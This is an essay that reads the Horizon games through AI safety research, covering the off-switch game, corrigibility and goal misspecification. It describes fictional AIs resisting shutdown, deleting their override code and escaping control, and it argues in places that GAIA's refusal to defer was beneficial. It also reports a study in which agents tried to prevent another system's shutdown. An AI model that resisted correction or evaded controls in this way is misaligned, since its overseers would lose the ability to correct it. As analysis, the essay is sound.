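| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

A robot that is completely certain gains nothing from oversight, even by a perfect overseer. If the overseer makes occasional mistakes, even a robot that is 99 per cent sure does better by disabling its off-switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off-switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that if the human is fallible, the robot will disable the switch unless it has some uncertainty.

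### Was GAIA too certain?

GAIA behaved like the robot in the table's last row. If it was certain that any living biosphere was worth keeping, it could never assign a negative value to carrying on, whatever HADES concluded.

GAIA may instead have had doubts about the biosphere and thought HADES was a bad judge of it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) separates a machine's confidence in its own decision from its confidence that the overseer will decide well. If GAIA merely distrusted HADES, Tate could have given HADES better data and let GAIA check its reasoning, but better data wouldn't have helped if GAIA was certain that life should be preserved. The lengths GAIA went to for simulated plants suggest it was certain, though it may not have known they were simulated.

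GAIA was much more willing to accept the master override, a switch for itself, than HADES. In Game Rant's version, it requested the device. The off-switch game can explain this. GAIA could reasonably be unsure what it would become after centuries alone, though it apparently had no such doubts about plants, and it trusted Sobeck to decide well.

AI agents have also protected other systems. In tests by researchers from Stuttgart and Oxford, agents assigned to supervise another system tried to prevent its shutdown in 38.3 per cent of cases, according to AOinform (2026).

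Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an underconfident machine is ineffective, and if GAIA had been given enough doubt to seek a second opinion on every meadow, it would have had nobody to ask. Doubt might not have made GAIA accept correction, either. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine that must maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Similarly, GAIA could have been very unsure which plants would thrive and still have refused to let anyone remove them.

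Another approach doesn't depend on doubt. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for agents with no preference between a longer and a shorter run. This would help with a machine that tries to preserve itself, but GAIA's problem was that it tried to preserve everyone else.

### The signal

GAIA managed Earth's biosphere for centuries after the last reset. At 8:45 a.m. on 26 August 3020, the extinction signal reached GAIA Prime. It came from Sirius, 8.6 light-years away, where Nemesis had been broadcasting it since January 3012.

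In the sequel, the restored GAIA works out from the distance that the signal came from Sirius, and wrongly blames Far Zenith, which had settled there. Tilda van der Meer, one of the colonists, eventually tells Aloy that the sender was Nemesis, a program the colonists had abandoned without deleting after their attempt to store human minds failed. GameSpot calls this treatment effectively torture. After Nemesis destroyed the colony, it expected the survivors to flee to Earth and tried to make Earth uninhabitable before they arrived.

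The signal was meant for HADES alone and freed the other eight functions by accident. It also contained instructions for HADES to report back if GAIA destroyed itself, and information about how to get through the colonists' shields. It is less clear how Nemesis knew so much about HADES. It may have learned from the colonists' copied minds, since Far Zenith's informant in Project Zero Dawn had worked on HADES.

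HADES immediately tried to seize the terraforming system, and GAIA couldn't fend it off because Tate had spent months making sure she would lose such a fight. His work also made HADES the ideal weapon for anyone who could take it over.

The takeover can't have been instant, since GAIA had time to order its reactor to overload, hoping to destroy HADES along with itself. It expected the terraforming system to become chaotic and eventually break down without it, so it also ordered the birth of Sobeck's clone and recorded a message for her. HADES responded with a virus that dissolved the code tying it and the other functions to the facility, and they all escaped before the explosion, according to Horizon Wiki.

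GAIA's refusal to give in was a dangerous fault in Tate's simulations, but it saved every living thing on Earth in 3020 because the overseer was different. Deferring is worth 8 in the example above because the overseer stops only harmful actions. If the overseer stops everything, deferring is worth 0, and a robot that expects to do 4 points' worth of good should refuse. A perfectly corrigible GAIA would have been safe only as long as nobody tampered with HADES.

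The explosion left nothing to manage the planet. About twenty years later, superstorms were becoming regular and plants increasingly toxic, according to Horizon Wiki's *GAIA’s subordinate functions*. GAIA had prevented immediate extinction by accepting a slower breakdown that somebody might be able to repair.

### HADES without its machines

HADES escaped into the computer core of a wrecked Horus in the jungle southwest of Meridian. It could no longer reverse the terraforming, because it had lost control of the system, and it couldn't move. Sylens answered its call for help and repaired the core until HADES could speak.

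HADES wanted to wake the swarm from the Spire, but the Carja tribe controlled the surrounding land, so it needed an army. Sylens suggested recruiting the losing side of the tribe's civil war, and had HADES pose as the Buried Shadow, the devil of their religion. The resulting cult, the Eclipse, dug up Scarabs and Khopeshes for HADES and communicated through dozens of Focuses that Sylens had repaired.

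Once the network was running, HADES ordered the cult to kill Sylens. He overheard the order through a back door he had secretly built into the network, a feature Faro had kept out of the swarm.

HADES later saw Aloy through the Focus of Olin, a man the cult had forced to spy by abducting his family. It recognised her face as Sobeck's and ordered the massacre at her coming-of-age ceremony. Aloy was a threat to HADES because only Sobeck's genetic signature could activate the master override.

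The plan might not have ended all life. According to Horizon Wiki, HADES couldn't restore the robots' biomass conversion on its own, and it never tried to revive the Horus it lived in for almost two decades. Without biomass conversion the robots couldn't have used forests as fuel, and without a Horus they would have had no factory. During the battle for Meridian, buried Khopeshes did start digging themselves out in several lands, and the Spire's signal might have restored both biomass conversion and a Horus. If it hadn't, HADES might have started a terrible war without causing a second extinction.

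### Twenty years to press a button

When HADES rebelled, the master override was still in the control room of GAIA Prime, and nobody alive could use it. GAIA arranged for the birth of a new authorised user, who needed almost twenty years to grow up, find out what the device was and climb a mountain to retrieve it. The plan worked only because HADES had lost its machines and needed nearly as long to raise an army.

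The designers could have authorised more people, but that might not have helped, because Faro killed all the other senior scientists in one room. An authorisation that could pass to educated descendants would have been more useful if there had been any, but because of Faro there were none.

Aloy fixed the override to a lance from Sylens and drove the lance into HADES's core at the foot of the Spire. The robots that HADES had woken shut down. But the override did not purge HADES, because Sylens had rigged the lance to transfer it into a container of his own, according to Horizon Wiki's *Master Override*. He then tortured HADES with holograms of living things until it told him about Nemesis and its memory began to deteriorate. Months later, Aloy found what was left of HADES outside LATOPOLIS, where Tate had first trained it, and used the override to purge it.

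She also used the device to return other freed functions to their original code. She erased only HADES, and no copies remain because Faro's purge deleted most of them and water ruined those in LATOPOLIS. The restored GAIA can't reset a failed biosphere, but a reset would now be mass murder because people live all over the surface.

### A goal without its condition

HADES was meant to destroy a failed biosphere, but after the signal it set out to destroy the biosphere whether or not it had failed. GamesRadar's *Horizon Zero Dawn ending* describes HADES as simply following its core function. On this view, the signal removed the requirement that the biosphere had failed and gave HADES the independence to act without it, while everything else about HADES was Tate's work.

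Horizon Wiki goes further and describes HADES as filled with antipathy for life. Some of its behaviour fits this description. It raged when Aloy survived, mocked her when it was helpless, and apparently found images of living things painful. A program that had only lost a condition from its instructions would have no reason to gloat. But HADES might have developed something like hatred if it had become conscious with only one purpose and living things had frustrated that purpose for twenty years.

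The cause was tampering by Nemesis, which deliberately changed HADES's goal from outside, against the wishes of everyone who had built HADES. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the signal a cyber-attack. The original goal was specified correctly, since HADES had wiped out three biospheres that warranted destruction and then let GAIA take over again.

The designers had still left HADES dangerously exposed to outside signals. Tate tested it at LATOPOLIS, which no signal could reach, but the project then installed it at GAIA Prime, which could receive transmissions from space. GAIA Prime couldn't be sealed in the same way because it had to communicate with machines all over the world, and MINERVA was supposed to provide a firewall and hide GAIA's location. But HADES didn't need to stay connected for 852 years after its last use. The risk became much harder to justify in 2326, when people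 began living outside.

GAIA's machines could presumably have disconnected HADES. That would have prevented the disaster but violated the fourth condition of Soares and colleagues, because GAIA would have been removing a check on its own power. An AI with a record of sabotaging HADES shouldn't be the one to decide that HADES is no longer necessary. Graduates of APOLLO's schools could have made that decision, but because of Faro there were no graduates.

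## HEPHAESTUS, which protects its machines by killing people

Nemesis aimed the extinction signal at HADES and freed HEPHAESTUS by accident. HEPHAESTUS began attacking people without orders, while continuing the job Project Zero Dawn had given it, which was to design, build and maintain the terraforming machines.

GAIA used HEPHAESTUS to control the Cauldrons, the automated underground factories that made these machines. Most gathered or refined a single material. For example, some turned plants into a fuel called Blaze, and others recycled wrecked machines into metal blocks. There were also carriers and scouts, but Horizon Wiki lists no class built for fighting.

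Nobody could know in 2065 what machines a dead planet would need, so HEPHAESTUS had to be able to invent them. Its lead scientist brought together robotics engineers and specialists in machine cognition, according to Horizon Wiki's *Margo Shĕn*. TV Tropes' *Characters / Horizon Zero Dawn* describes HEPHAESTUS as the only subordinate function explicitly programmed to think up new solutions.

For centuries, when people hunted the machines for parts, GAIA accepted the losses and had the machines run away. The losses were sustainable if TV Tropes is right that HEPHAESTUS can replace machines at least as fast as people destroy them.

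### The Derangement

Once it was independent, HEPHAESTUS treated the hunting of its machines as an attack. It reprogrammed existing machines to attack people on sight, then designed combat models such as the Thunderjaw, a heavily armed machine shaped like a tyrannosaur. Scouts that had looked for land to terraform became sentries for the herds. When hunters learned to beat the combat models, HEPHAESTUS released a second wave, the hunter-killers.

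Horizon Wiki's history of the subordinate functions gives that order. Its page on Shĕn instead puts the combat models first, as guards for other machines, then general aggression, and finally an attempt to reduce the human population. The Shĕn page cites an in-game log, so it may be closer to the primary evidence, but the first order is more plausible as engineering because changing existing machines' software is much quicker than designing new machines. In both versions, HEPHAESTUS used more force each time the last measure failed.

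The player's kills contribute to this escalation. After Aloy has killed 15 Striders, which are common horse-like machines, every Strider she meets has extra armour. Thunderjaws gain extra armour after only two kills. The old Chariot robots never improve, because no factory makes them any more.

The Derangement also led people to kill each other. Horizon Wiki's page on Shĕn says it set off the Red Raids, in which the Carja seized people from other tribes for sacrifice. HEPHAESTUS did not help plan the raids, but any account of the harm its policy caused should include them.

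TV Tropes reports an explanation by a friendlier AI, apparently CYAN, that HEPHAESTUS aims to make it untenable to hunt machines. It doesn't want to exterminate humanity. This works badly as a deterrent. A tribe that gave up hunting would lose its supply of parts and gain nothing, because HEPHAESTUS wouldn't notice that one tribe had stopped. HEPHAESTUS also never announces terms that people could accept. They only find that the machines are more dangerous than last year, so they need better weapons, which they make from machine parts.

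### CYAN and the volcano

In 3035, CYAN, the AI that keeps the Yellowstone supervolcano from erupting, received a request to connect over a network. CYAN had already met the local Banuk tribe, but this request seemed to come from people who understood technology, and it was eager to talk to them. The sender was HEPHAESTUS, which flooded CYAN with malicious code. CYAN fought back several times before giving in, according to BreezeWiki's *CYAN (Horizon)*. Before HEPHAESTUS cut it off, CYAN called for help to Ourea, a Banuk shaman who had befriended it.

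HEPHAESTUS wanted the site for its nearly unlimited geothermal energy, according to the fan-made role-playing guide *CYAN*. It turned the facility into a new factory, Cauldron EPSILON, and produced stronger versions of existing machines that Aloy couldn't hack. It also built towers that repaired the machines during fights.

Aloy, Ourea and Ourea's brother Aratak broke in five years later. By then HEPHAESTUS was preparing thousands of hostile machines, according to Horizon Wiki's *The Forge of Winter*. A power surge threw Aloy back when she tried to override the core, so Ourea took the spear and completed the override, which killed her. CYAN then destroyed the Cauldron. CYAN expects the remains of the facility to hold back the volcano for another 3,337 years.

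HEPHAESTUS captured CYAN, whose facility had a power supply that HEPHAESTUS could use. The capture is hard to describe as self-defence, since CYAN hadn't harmed any machines. A program with almost any large goal would have had a reason to take the facility, and HEPHAESTUS had no rule against it.

CYAN seems to have learned from the attack. In the sequel, it doesn't answer when the restored GAIA tries to contact it. That is sensible, but it also means GAIA can't reach another safe AI that might have helped it.

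### Out of reach

Aloy could drive a lance into HADES because it hid in a single wrecked robot, but HEPHAESTUS spread through the network that connects all the world's Cauldrons and could leave any Cauldron she entered. In Horizon Wiki's *About HEPHAESTUS*, Beta, a second clone of Sobeck whom Far Zenith had raised, suggests that it may have spread because no single processor was big enough for it, or because it was looking for the code environment it knew best.

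Beta also noticed that HEPHAESTUS's code had grown, which suggested that it could rewrite at least parts of itself. She worried that it might change the rules about who could access it. It had already done so by deleting the code that made it obey the master override.

Like GAIA in Travis Tate's tests, HEPHAESTUS had a reason to resist correction, because the override would have returned it to GAIA's control and GAIA would have stopped it from killing hunters. This is a clear failure of corrigibility, and it happened after the designers had installed a working override.

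Aloy had to use Omega clearance instead, the secret access that Ted Faro had used to erase APOLLO. The project's scientists would certainly have removed this back door if they had found it, but it was now the only way left to control HEPHAESTUS. This was luck, and Faro deserves no credit for it. It does suggest that a control is more useful if the machine can't delete it, though the story doesn't explain why HEPHAESTUS could delete the other control but not this one.

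The trap was at Cauldron GEMINI, where HEPHAESTUS evaded GAIA's first attempt to subdue it and fled deeper into the factory. According to *Horizon Forbidden West Gemini Walkthrough* (FranciRoosters, 2022), Aloy then went through two side chambers, killing the machines HEPHAESTUS sent and taking over each chamber's link to the network, which drove it back to the core. She then took over the last link in the assembly chamber, leaving HEPHAESTUS no way to escape.

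Far Zenith arrived at that moment and stole both AIs. During Aloy's later assault on its base, Beta released HEPHAESTUS into the base's systems. HEPHAESTUS built an army that destroyed Far Zenith's Specters, combat drones centuries more advanced than anything Faro had sold. It then escaped back into the Cauldrons. At the end of the sequel it is still free and better protected, and Beta fears that Far Zenith's technology has made it much more powerful.

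Aloy's side had good reason to release HEPHAESTUS, since they had no other way to beat the Specters, but they knew it would go back to killing hunters.

### When a death costs nothing

HEPHAESTUS comes closest of the story's machines to a case of misspecification. The swarm's goal is unknown, and Nemesis deliberately changed HADES's purpose, but HEPHAESTUS kept its original task of maintaining the machines. That task was a means to a living Earth with people on it, a larger purpose that only GAIA had to consider.

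An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose hunters in one valley would destroy 100 machines a year if the machines ignored them. Fleeing would save 60 of those machines. Killing hunters would save 90, but five people would die each year. Suppose also that GAIA considers one human death as bad as losing 20 machines.

| What the planner counts | Machines flee | Machines kill hunters | Better choice |
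|---|---|---|---|
| Machines saved, minus 20 for each death | 60 | 90 − 100 = −10 | Flee |
| Machines saved, minus 6 for each death | 60 | 90 − 30 = 60 | Tie |
| Machines saved only | 60 | 90 | Kill |

The planner switches to killing when human deaths no longer count against a plan, although it values machines exactly as much as before. Killing saves 30 more machines but takes five lives, so the planner chooses it whenever a life counts for less than six machines.

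The role-playing guide *HEPHAESTUS* attributes the change to the loss of GAIA's empathy for people, which fits the bottom row. The machines had been running away for centuries, so HEPHAESTUS had an alternative to building stronger ones, although the guide says it had none.

The table leaves out the factory time needed to build combat machines. Suppose the valley needs 40 new ones a year, and each takes as much factory time as one terraforming machine. If the machines flee, the valley loses 40 terraforming machines to hunters. If they kill, it ends up 50 short, because hunters still destroy ten and the factory builds 40 fewer. A program whose only goal was a living planet, and which didn't care who died, would still have the machines flee. It would prefer killing only if fewer than 30 combat machines were enough, or if it expected the hunters to give up soon.

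After nearly twenty years, the hunters hadn't given up, and HEPHAESTUS was still designing machines more for combat than for terraforming while the storms got worse. This suggests that protecting machines had become an end in itself. Game8's *HEPHAESTUS Profile and Backstory* calls the result "a warped set of priorities".

There is some evidence against this diagnosis. In the log that Horizon Wiki cites, HEPHAESTUS judges people to be a threat to plants, animals and the biosphere, as well as to its machines. TV Tropes takes this to mean that HEPHAESTUS wouldn't be satisfied even if everyone in the world stopped hunting. If so, it still cared about a living Earth but no longer saw people as part of what made it valuable.

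I would not put much weight on either version. A program worried about plants might build more machines to tend them, but HEPHAESTUS had always relied on others to tell it what the plants needed.

 The omission of human life is much better supported, because it fits both versions.

Ben McCaw, the lead writer, named the 1984 film *2010* as a main inspiration for *The Frozen Wilds*. In that film, an engineer works out that the computer HAL killed its crew because officials had given it conflicting orders. McCaw may have been thinking more of CYAN, but HAL, like HEPHAESTUS, killed people by following its instructions.

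### The programs that didn't attack

The same signal freed all nine functions, and most of them hurt nobody on purpose.

| Function | Where it went | What it did | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AETHER | A ruined air museum | Caused storms | Rejoined GAIA without a fight |
| POSEIDON | Las Vegas | Barricaded itself in | Rejoined GAIA without a fight |
| DEMETER | A Faro facility | Barricaded itself in and spread harmful vines | Rejoined GAIA without a fight |
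| MINERVA | A repair bay called TAU | Told visitors to leave | Aloy persuaded it to rejoin |
| APOLLO, ARTEMIS and ELEUTHIA | Not known | Not known | Far Zenith captured them, and GAIA later absorbed them |
| HADES | A wrecked Horus | Tried to end all life | Aloy purged it |
| HEPHAESTUS | The Cauldron network | Killed hunters | Escaped |

According to BreezeWiki, GAIA describes AETHER as "lost and scared". Horizon Wiki also uses the phrase for POSEIDON and DEMETER. AETHER doesn't resist when Aloy offers to take it home.

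MINERVA was in a worse state. It had finished its only task, cracking the swarm's codes, centuries before it became conscious. It switched off the lights, shut doors and hid its console from Aloy's party until she explained that she wanted to reunite it with GAIA. "Misery... will cease?" it asked. Rejoining meant returning to its original code and losing its self-awareness, so TV Tropes compares the process to a mercy killing. Aloy's success is a little uncomfortable because the functions that gave her the least trouble were those that didn't much want to go on existing as they were.

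The games never explain why one event produced such different results, but the functions' tasks explain much of the difference. Each function seems to have kept its old task after becoming independent, and people were an obstacle to only some of those tasks. HADES existed to destroy life. People damaged HEPHAESTUS's machines every day, but no tribe was affecting the atmosphere enough for AETHER to notice.

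That can't be the whole explanation, because people also cut down DEMETER's plants and hunt ARTEMIS's animals. HEPHAESTUS also had more power than MINERVA, with factories all over the world while MINERVA had only a building. The game doesn't show whether MINERVA responded mildly because it lacked malice or because it lacked the means to do more, a question raised on TV Tropes. A frightened AI that controlled the Cauldrons might have done more than turn off the lights.

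The others were also dangerous, though they meant no harm. AETHER caused storms by trying to manage the atmosphere without guidance. DEMETER detected Faro robots eating living matter and released vines that the robots couldn't digest. The vines kept spreading after the robots had gone, and crowded out the native plants, because DEMETER had set no condition for ending the defence.

### Safe only under supervision

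HEPHAESTUS worked on the same planet as the new humans for 694 years before the signal, and its machines were generally harmless. GAIA controlled HEPHAESTUS throughout that time, so this record gave no indication of what HEPHAESTUS would do alone. An inspector in 3019 could still reasonably have called the system safe.

The system wasn't completely safe under GAIA either. The robots in ELEUTHIA's nurseries were allowed to give unruly children electric shocks. With APOLLO gone, nothing moved the children on to the next stage, so the robots kept treating them as small children, and shocking them, into adulthood. GAIA was in charge throughout, but it either couldn't or didn't change the robots' rules, and a supervisor that misses one bad rule may miss others.

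Blaming the design may be unfair, because Sobeck's team built nine tools, which Nemesis later turned into agents. Tools aren't usually expected to have their own values, just as nobody expects a car's engine to keep the car from hitting a wall. The designers also had little reason to expect a hostile AI near Sirius, since they believed that Far Zenith's ship had exploded. Giving every function a concern for human life would have meant checking nine sets of values instead of one.

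This is a strong defence of the designers, but their design was still partly at fault. They relied on GAIA alone to keep the functions in check, and GAIA might have failed for many reasons over a thousand years, such as an earthquake or a reactor fault. Many trains have a handle that applies the brakes if the driver lets go, but Zero Dawn had no similar safeguard against the loss of GAIA. The signal explains how HEPHAESTUS became able to choose its own methods, but its task left out human life because of how the team had divided the work.

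The biosphere still needed machines when GAIA fell silent, so shutting down every Cauldron would have been a poor remedy. A better rule would have let the Cauldrons build only designs that GAIA had already approved, and would have blocked changes to the machines' behavior. Equipment that HEPHAESTUS couldn't rewrite would have had to enforce the rule. Even then, HEPHAESTUS could have built a new Cauldron without that equipment, just as it was able to build EPSILON inside CYAN's volcano. The rule might still have given the tribes some years of docile machines, which would have been worth having.

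After the sequel, GAIA expects to stabilise the biosphere within a year using the functions it has recovered, even without HEPHAESTUS. Sylens is considering whether he could use the knowledge in the recovered copy of APOLLO to build a substitute for HEPHAESTUS. If he builds one that knows only how to make machines, GAIA will again be the only thing stopping it from killing the people who hunt them.

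## How critics, scholars and players have read the story

Most reviewers in 2017 treated HEPHAESTUS's machines as animals to hunt, and said little about why they had turned hostile. The game's reviews averaged 89 out of 100 on Metacritic. Jeff Marchiafava wrote in Game Informer that the machines "absolutely steal the show". At IGN, Lucy O'Brien liked how scanning a machine for weak points and shooting off its parts made each fight different. Critics generally praised the story and setting, and complained mostly about thin role-playing systems and a familiar open-world design.

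VICE's *Horizon Zero Dawn Might Make You Actually Yearn for a Post-Post-Apocalyptic Earth* pointed out that other games had already put the remains of ancient AI in a pastoral fantasy world. It still credited Guerrilla with a "highly original vision" for setting futuristic machines beside societies that seemed loosely based on Iron Age ones.

Reviews are poor evidence of what critics thought of the disaster, because many appeared before the game went on sale and explaining Ted Faro or Zero Dawn would have spoiled the mystery. Scholars didn't have to avoid spoilers. *The Garden of Humanity* (Schmidt, 2020), a master's project at the University of Waterloo, lists earlier studies of the game's cultural appropriation, characters, aesthetics and propaganda, among other subjects, but none of AI safety.

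### Machines as fellow creatures

In *Post-Apocalyptic Nonhuman Characters in Horizon*, Fernández-Caro (2019) draws on posthumanism and animal studies, which question the sharp line between humans and everything else. He places humans, animals and machines on a "continuum of life forms", and calls the machines "postmodern animals" because they are more than tools in the story. Aloy can move between these groups because she was born from a machine and grew up on the edge of a society led by women. He argues that empathy is the key to understanding her world.

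The sound design partly supports him. Guerrilla's sound team gave the terraforming machines personalities, imagining the Watcher, a small scout, as a "crazy Chihuahua" and the crab-like Shell-Walker as a grumpy worker who resents his job. The old Faro robots, such as the Scarab, have no voices and only clank. A player can easily feel sorry for a Watcher, but Guerrilla made it hard to feel anything for a Scarab, so the machines that ended the world are missing from the continuum.

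Pity for a Watcher is better evidence of the sound team's skill than of the machine's ability to feel. GAIA's freed subordinate functions are better candidates for empathy, especially MINERVA, which asked whether its misery would end.

Woolbright's peer-reviewed video essay *Ecofeminism and Gaia Theory in Horizon Zero Dawn* (2018) presents Aloy as an ecofeminist heroine. Ecofeminists hold that the domination of nature and the domination of women have common roots. Woolbright observes that the plot sets nature against technology, but that the machines show how closely the two can be linked when an ethics of care guides them.

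The Gaia theory in her title is the idea that living things and their surroundings form a single system that regulates itself without a manager. It doesn't fit the game very well, because GAIA manages the game's Earth, and storms and toxic plants spread within twenty years of its loss.

Woolbright's point about care is stronger, and HEPHAESTUS is better evidence for it than GAIA's success. HEPHAESTUS's factories made machines that fled from hunters while GAIA was in charge, but began making ones that killed hunters once GAIA was gone.

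Other scholars go further and treat the AIs as the main characters. *Imaginarios Ecodistópicos* (2026), an article in a Chilean journal, describes them as entities that inherited the Earth and set up an ecosystem free of earlier human ideas about the environment. The article is right that GAIA made nearly all the decisions, but "free" is an exaggeration. GAIA worked from samples people had collected in frozen zoos, in an order a human scientist had planned, and with values it had picked up from Elisabet Sobeck.

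*GAIA is a Cyborg?* (2020), a paper from Virginia Tech, examines whether GAIA could count as a person in an ecological sense. In *Life as We Don't Know It*, Paquet argues that people can't rethink their relationship with nonhumans and technology without also rethinking whether history moves in a line or a circle. His argument suits the plot, in which HADES restarts life three times and a copy of Sobeck has to stop the swarm that killed the original.

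### Is the hunting sustainable?

Scholars disagree most sharply about what the player spends most of the game doing, which is killing machines and taking their parts.

Faith, in *Technology Worship, Media Archaeology, and Zombie Media in Horizon Zero Dawn* (2018), describes the game's world as a healthy "hybrid ecology" in which the difference between living and synthetic creatures hardly matters. The tribes turn wires, tubes and metal plates into jewellery, armour, bows and money, and waste very little. He contrasts this with the roughly 50 million tons of electronic waste that people produce each year. He also borrows the term "zombie media" for devices that still work after their owners have thrown them away. The buried Faro robots fit the term almost literally, because they rise from the ground and eat living things.

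Andrei Nae and Eirini Bourontzi read Aloy's hunting of machines as colonial. Their chapter in Nae's *Video Games between Postcolonialism and Postcommunism* (2026) calls her a "colonial entrepreneur". Her Focus marks each machine's useful parts, which reduces the machine to what those parts are worth. The map encourages her to take over territory, and she has to keep hunting to pay for better equipment.

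They also apply the game scholar Víctor Navarro-Remesal's criteria for a "green" video game and conclude that Horizon does not meet them. Destroyed machines always come back, and the wrecks disappear without harming the land. They argue that this teaches players to expect endless growth in a world that always repairs itself.

The two readings are partly about different hunters. Faith describes the tribes, whose clothes and tools show how much of each machine they use, while Nae and Bourontzi describe the player, who can shoot a canister off a machine, take it and leave the rest to vanish. Both descriptions are accurate, but the player's actions probably matter more for what the game teaches, because the player repeats them hundreds of times. A player who wanted to spare the machines would soon run short of metal shards, which are used as money and to make arrows.

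The story complicates the charge that hunting has no consequences. Machines return because the Cauldrons build replacements, and Striders gain armour after Aloy has killed enough of them. This effect is lasting, but it falls on the hunter and leaves the landscape unchanged. Faith's account has a similar weakness. The hunting was sustainable for centuries because GAIA tolerated the losses, which the tribes did not know. Once HEPHAESTUS was independent, it reached a conclusion close to Nae and Bourontzi's and responded by building Thunderjaws.

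Nae and Bourontzi are less convincing about names. They argue that calling the Faro robots Scarab, Khopesh and Horus uses ancient Egypt to mark them as the enemy, within a Eurocentric division of good and evil. But HADES and HEPHAESTUS have Greek names and are enemies too.

Condis thinks the game gives players excellent opportunities to reflect on the environment, but that its spectacular fights undermine those opportunities. She relates this to "cruel optimism", the theorist Lauren Berlant's term for a hope that gets in the way of the thing hoped for. A player might enjoy saving the game's beautiful planet so much that saving the real one seems less urgent. At least one later scholar disputes her conclusion.

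Another criticism concerns the game's tribes. In 2017 Dia Lacina, a writer of Native American descent, objected to the game's use of words such as "braves" and "savage", and to reviewers who hadn't noticed a problem. John Gonzalez, the narrative director, replied that the team had meant no offense and had tried to choose its terms carefully. *Appropriation or Erasure?* (2023) compares Horizon with *Overwatch* and *inFAMOUS Second Son*, and finds that Indigenous cultures are more present in these games than Indigenous people are.

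This is a serious objection to a story set in the western United States. The new humans grew from embryos in a bunker, which explains why they have no ancestral traditions but not why the traditions they invented look so familiar.

The sequel may be a partial answer. In it, strangers land in America and plan to wipe out its inhabitants and take the land. A critic at Digital Trends thought Guerrilla might be trying to correct its past mistakes, and read the colonists as a comment on space-minded billionaires such as Jeff Bezos.

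### Waiting for a hero

Schmidt worries more about how comforting stories affect people facing a real crisis. She compares Horizon with *Jak II* and *Final Fantasy XIII*, two older games in which technology and damage to nature also lead towards catastrophe. Hope in these games appears just before the end or after it, usually in the form of a hero. She argues that the games support the false belief that nobody needs to act because humanity will endure.

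In Horizon the hero appears twice, first as Sobeck and then as her clone. Schmidt compares this pattern to belief in a messiah, which makes drastic action by everyone else seem pointless. She doesn't blame games for people's passivity, and says games may only reflect a wish to be saved. This makes her argument easier to defend, but it means she isn't claiming the game has changed anyone's behaviour.

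"Humanity will endure" is an odd lesson to draw from the story, since everyone dies in it. If the disaster is read as a tale of negligence, it is a strong argument for acting early, while customers could still refuse to buy the robots.

The game's backstory fits Schmidt's argument better. Once Faro had a reputation for saving the climate, the world trusted him with its armies. The writers clearly saw the danger of waiting for a hero in his case, even though they later gave the story two more heroes.

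### What it takes to run a green world

In her book *Playing Nature* (2019), Alenda Y. Chang, who studies media and the environment, argues that although Horizon's message is green, its detailed machines and forests depend on hardware and server farms that use a lot of energy. In Serpentine's *Playing Nature*, an interview about her work, Chang says she is as impressed as anyone by new graphics but remains sceptical of the platforms because of the energy and materials they use. She also blames the platforms for encouraging people to replace equipment that still works.

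VICE's *Gaming's Climate Dread in a 4K Streaming Ecosystem* reports that the original *Pong* drew about 10 watts, while the most powerful modern systems draw over 500. It also cites a study led by the energy researcher Evan Mills, which found in 2015 that gaming computers made up 2.5 per cent of personal computers but used 20 per cent of the energy. Moving to 4K displays, the article says, can raise a computer's consumption by up to 64 per cent.

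If a console and a television together draw 250 watts, a player who spends 50 hours on Horizon would use 12.5 kilowatt-hours, less than an average American home uses in half a day. For 24 million copies, the total would be roughly 300 million kilowatt-hours, or about a year's electricity for 29,000 such homes. The extra energy is probably much less, because many buyers never finish a game and most would have played something else instead.

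Servers matter less to Horizon than Chang's criticism might suggest, because the game is single-player and runs on the owner's machine. Her point about replacing equipment is stronger, since the 2024 remaster doesn't run on the PlayStation 4, the console Guerrilla made the original for.

Players rarely hear how much human work went into the machines. Guerrilla had about 270 employees on the game and hired 18 outside companies. One of them, Virtuos, had 65 people working on machines and bandit camps for more than two years. Michael Thomsen argued in The Outline that this industrial way of working hides what individual artists contribute.

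### The AI Aloy of 2025

A dispute about performers' work brought the game back into the news in March 2025. The Verge reported on a leaked internal video in which a Sony software director showed a prototype of Aloy that could hold a conversation. It answered his spoken questions in a synthetic voice with matching facial movements, and could also reply while he was playing.

The prototype used OpenAI's Whisper to turn the player's speech into text, the language models GPT-4 (from OpenAI) and Llama 3 (from Meta) to handle conversation and decisions, and Sony's own software to produce the voice and animate the face. The voice was stiff and sounded nothing like Ashly Burch, the actor who plays Aloy. Better language models were already available by then, so the demo is a poor guide to what a studio could build now.

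Burch responded in a video a few days later. Guerrilla had told her that the demo didn't represent anything in active development and used none of her performance, including her voice and facial data. She believed the studio but was still worried. Schomer writes in *'I Feel Worried' Ashly Burch Comments on Sony's AI Aloy* that Burch's concern went beyond the bot to the future of acting in games. She asked people to imagine a similar demo that did use an actor's voice or face, with the actor unable to do anything about it.

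Burch was thinking of the strike by her union, SAG-AFTRA, which had been out against major game companies since July 2024, largely over AI. She explained that performers wanted companies to get their consent before making an AI copy of them, to pay them fairly for it and to tell them how they were using it.

When Sony showed an AI-powered Aloy, players mostly noticed the irony. GamesRadar's *As Sony trots out an AI-powered Aloy, Horizon Zero Dawn fans revel* collected reactions from fans who disagreed about what the game was warning against. One called the whole game a warning against "this kind of nonsense". Another replied that the point was that misusing AI is bad, not AI itself. A third summed up the game as "don't replace humans with AI", and a fourth thought the point was that "billionaires are dumb".

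Each of these fans can cite something in the story. The first view is the hardest to defend, because an AI brings life back to Earth and the heroine spends the sequel trying to rebuild it. Misuse describes well what Faro did and what Nemesis did to HADES. It fits HEPHAESTUS less well, because nobody was using it when it began to kill hunters. The fan who complained about replacing people can point to the robot armies of the 2050s. The fourth fan can point to Faro and, in the sequel, a colony of rich escapees.

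GamesRadar gets the story slightly wrong when it says that a rogue AI destroyed the world by creating self-replicating robots. Faro's company created them, so the mistake shifts the blame from a negligent manufacturer to the machines.

The comparison between Sony's prototype, a chatbot with Aloy's face, and war machines that consume forests is fairly loose. The chatbot has more in common with Aloy herself, whom GAIA cloned from Sobeck long after anyone could ask Sobeck's permission.

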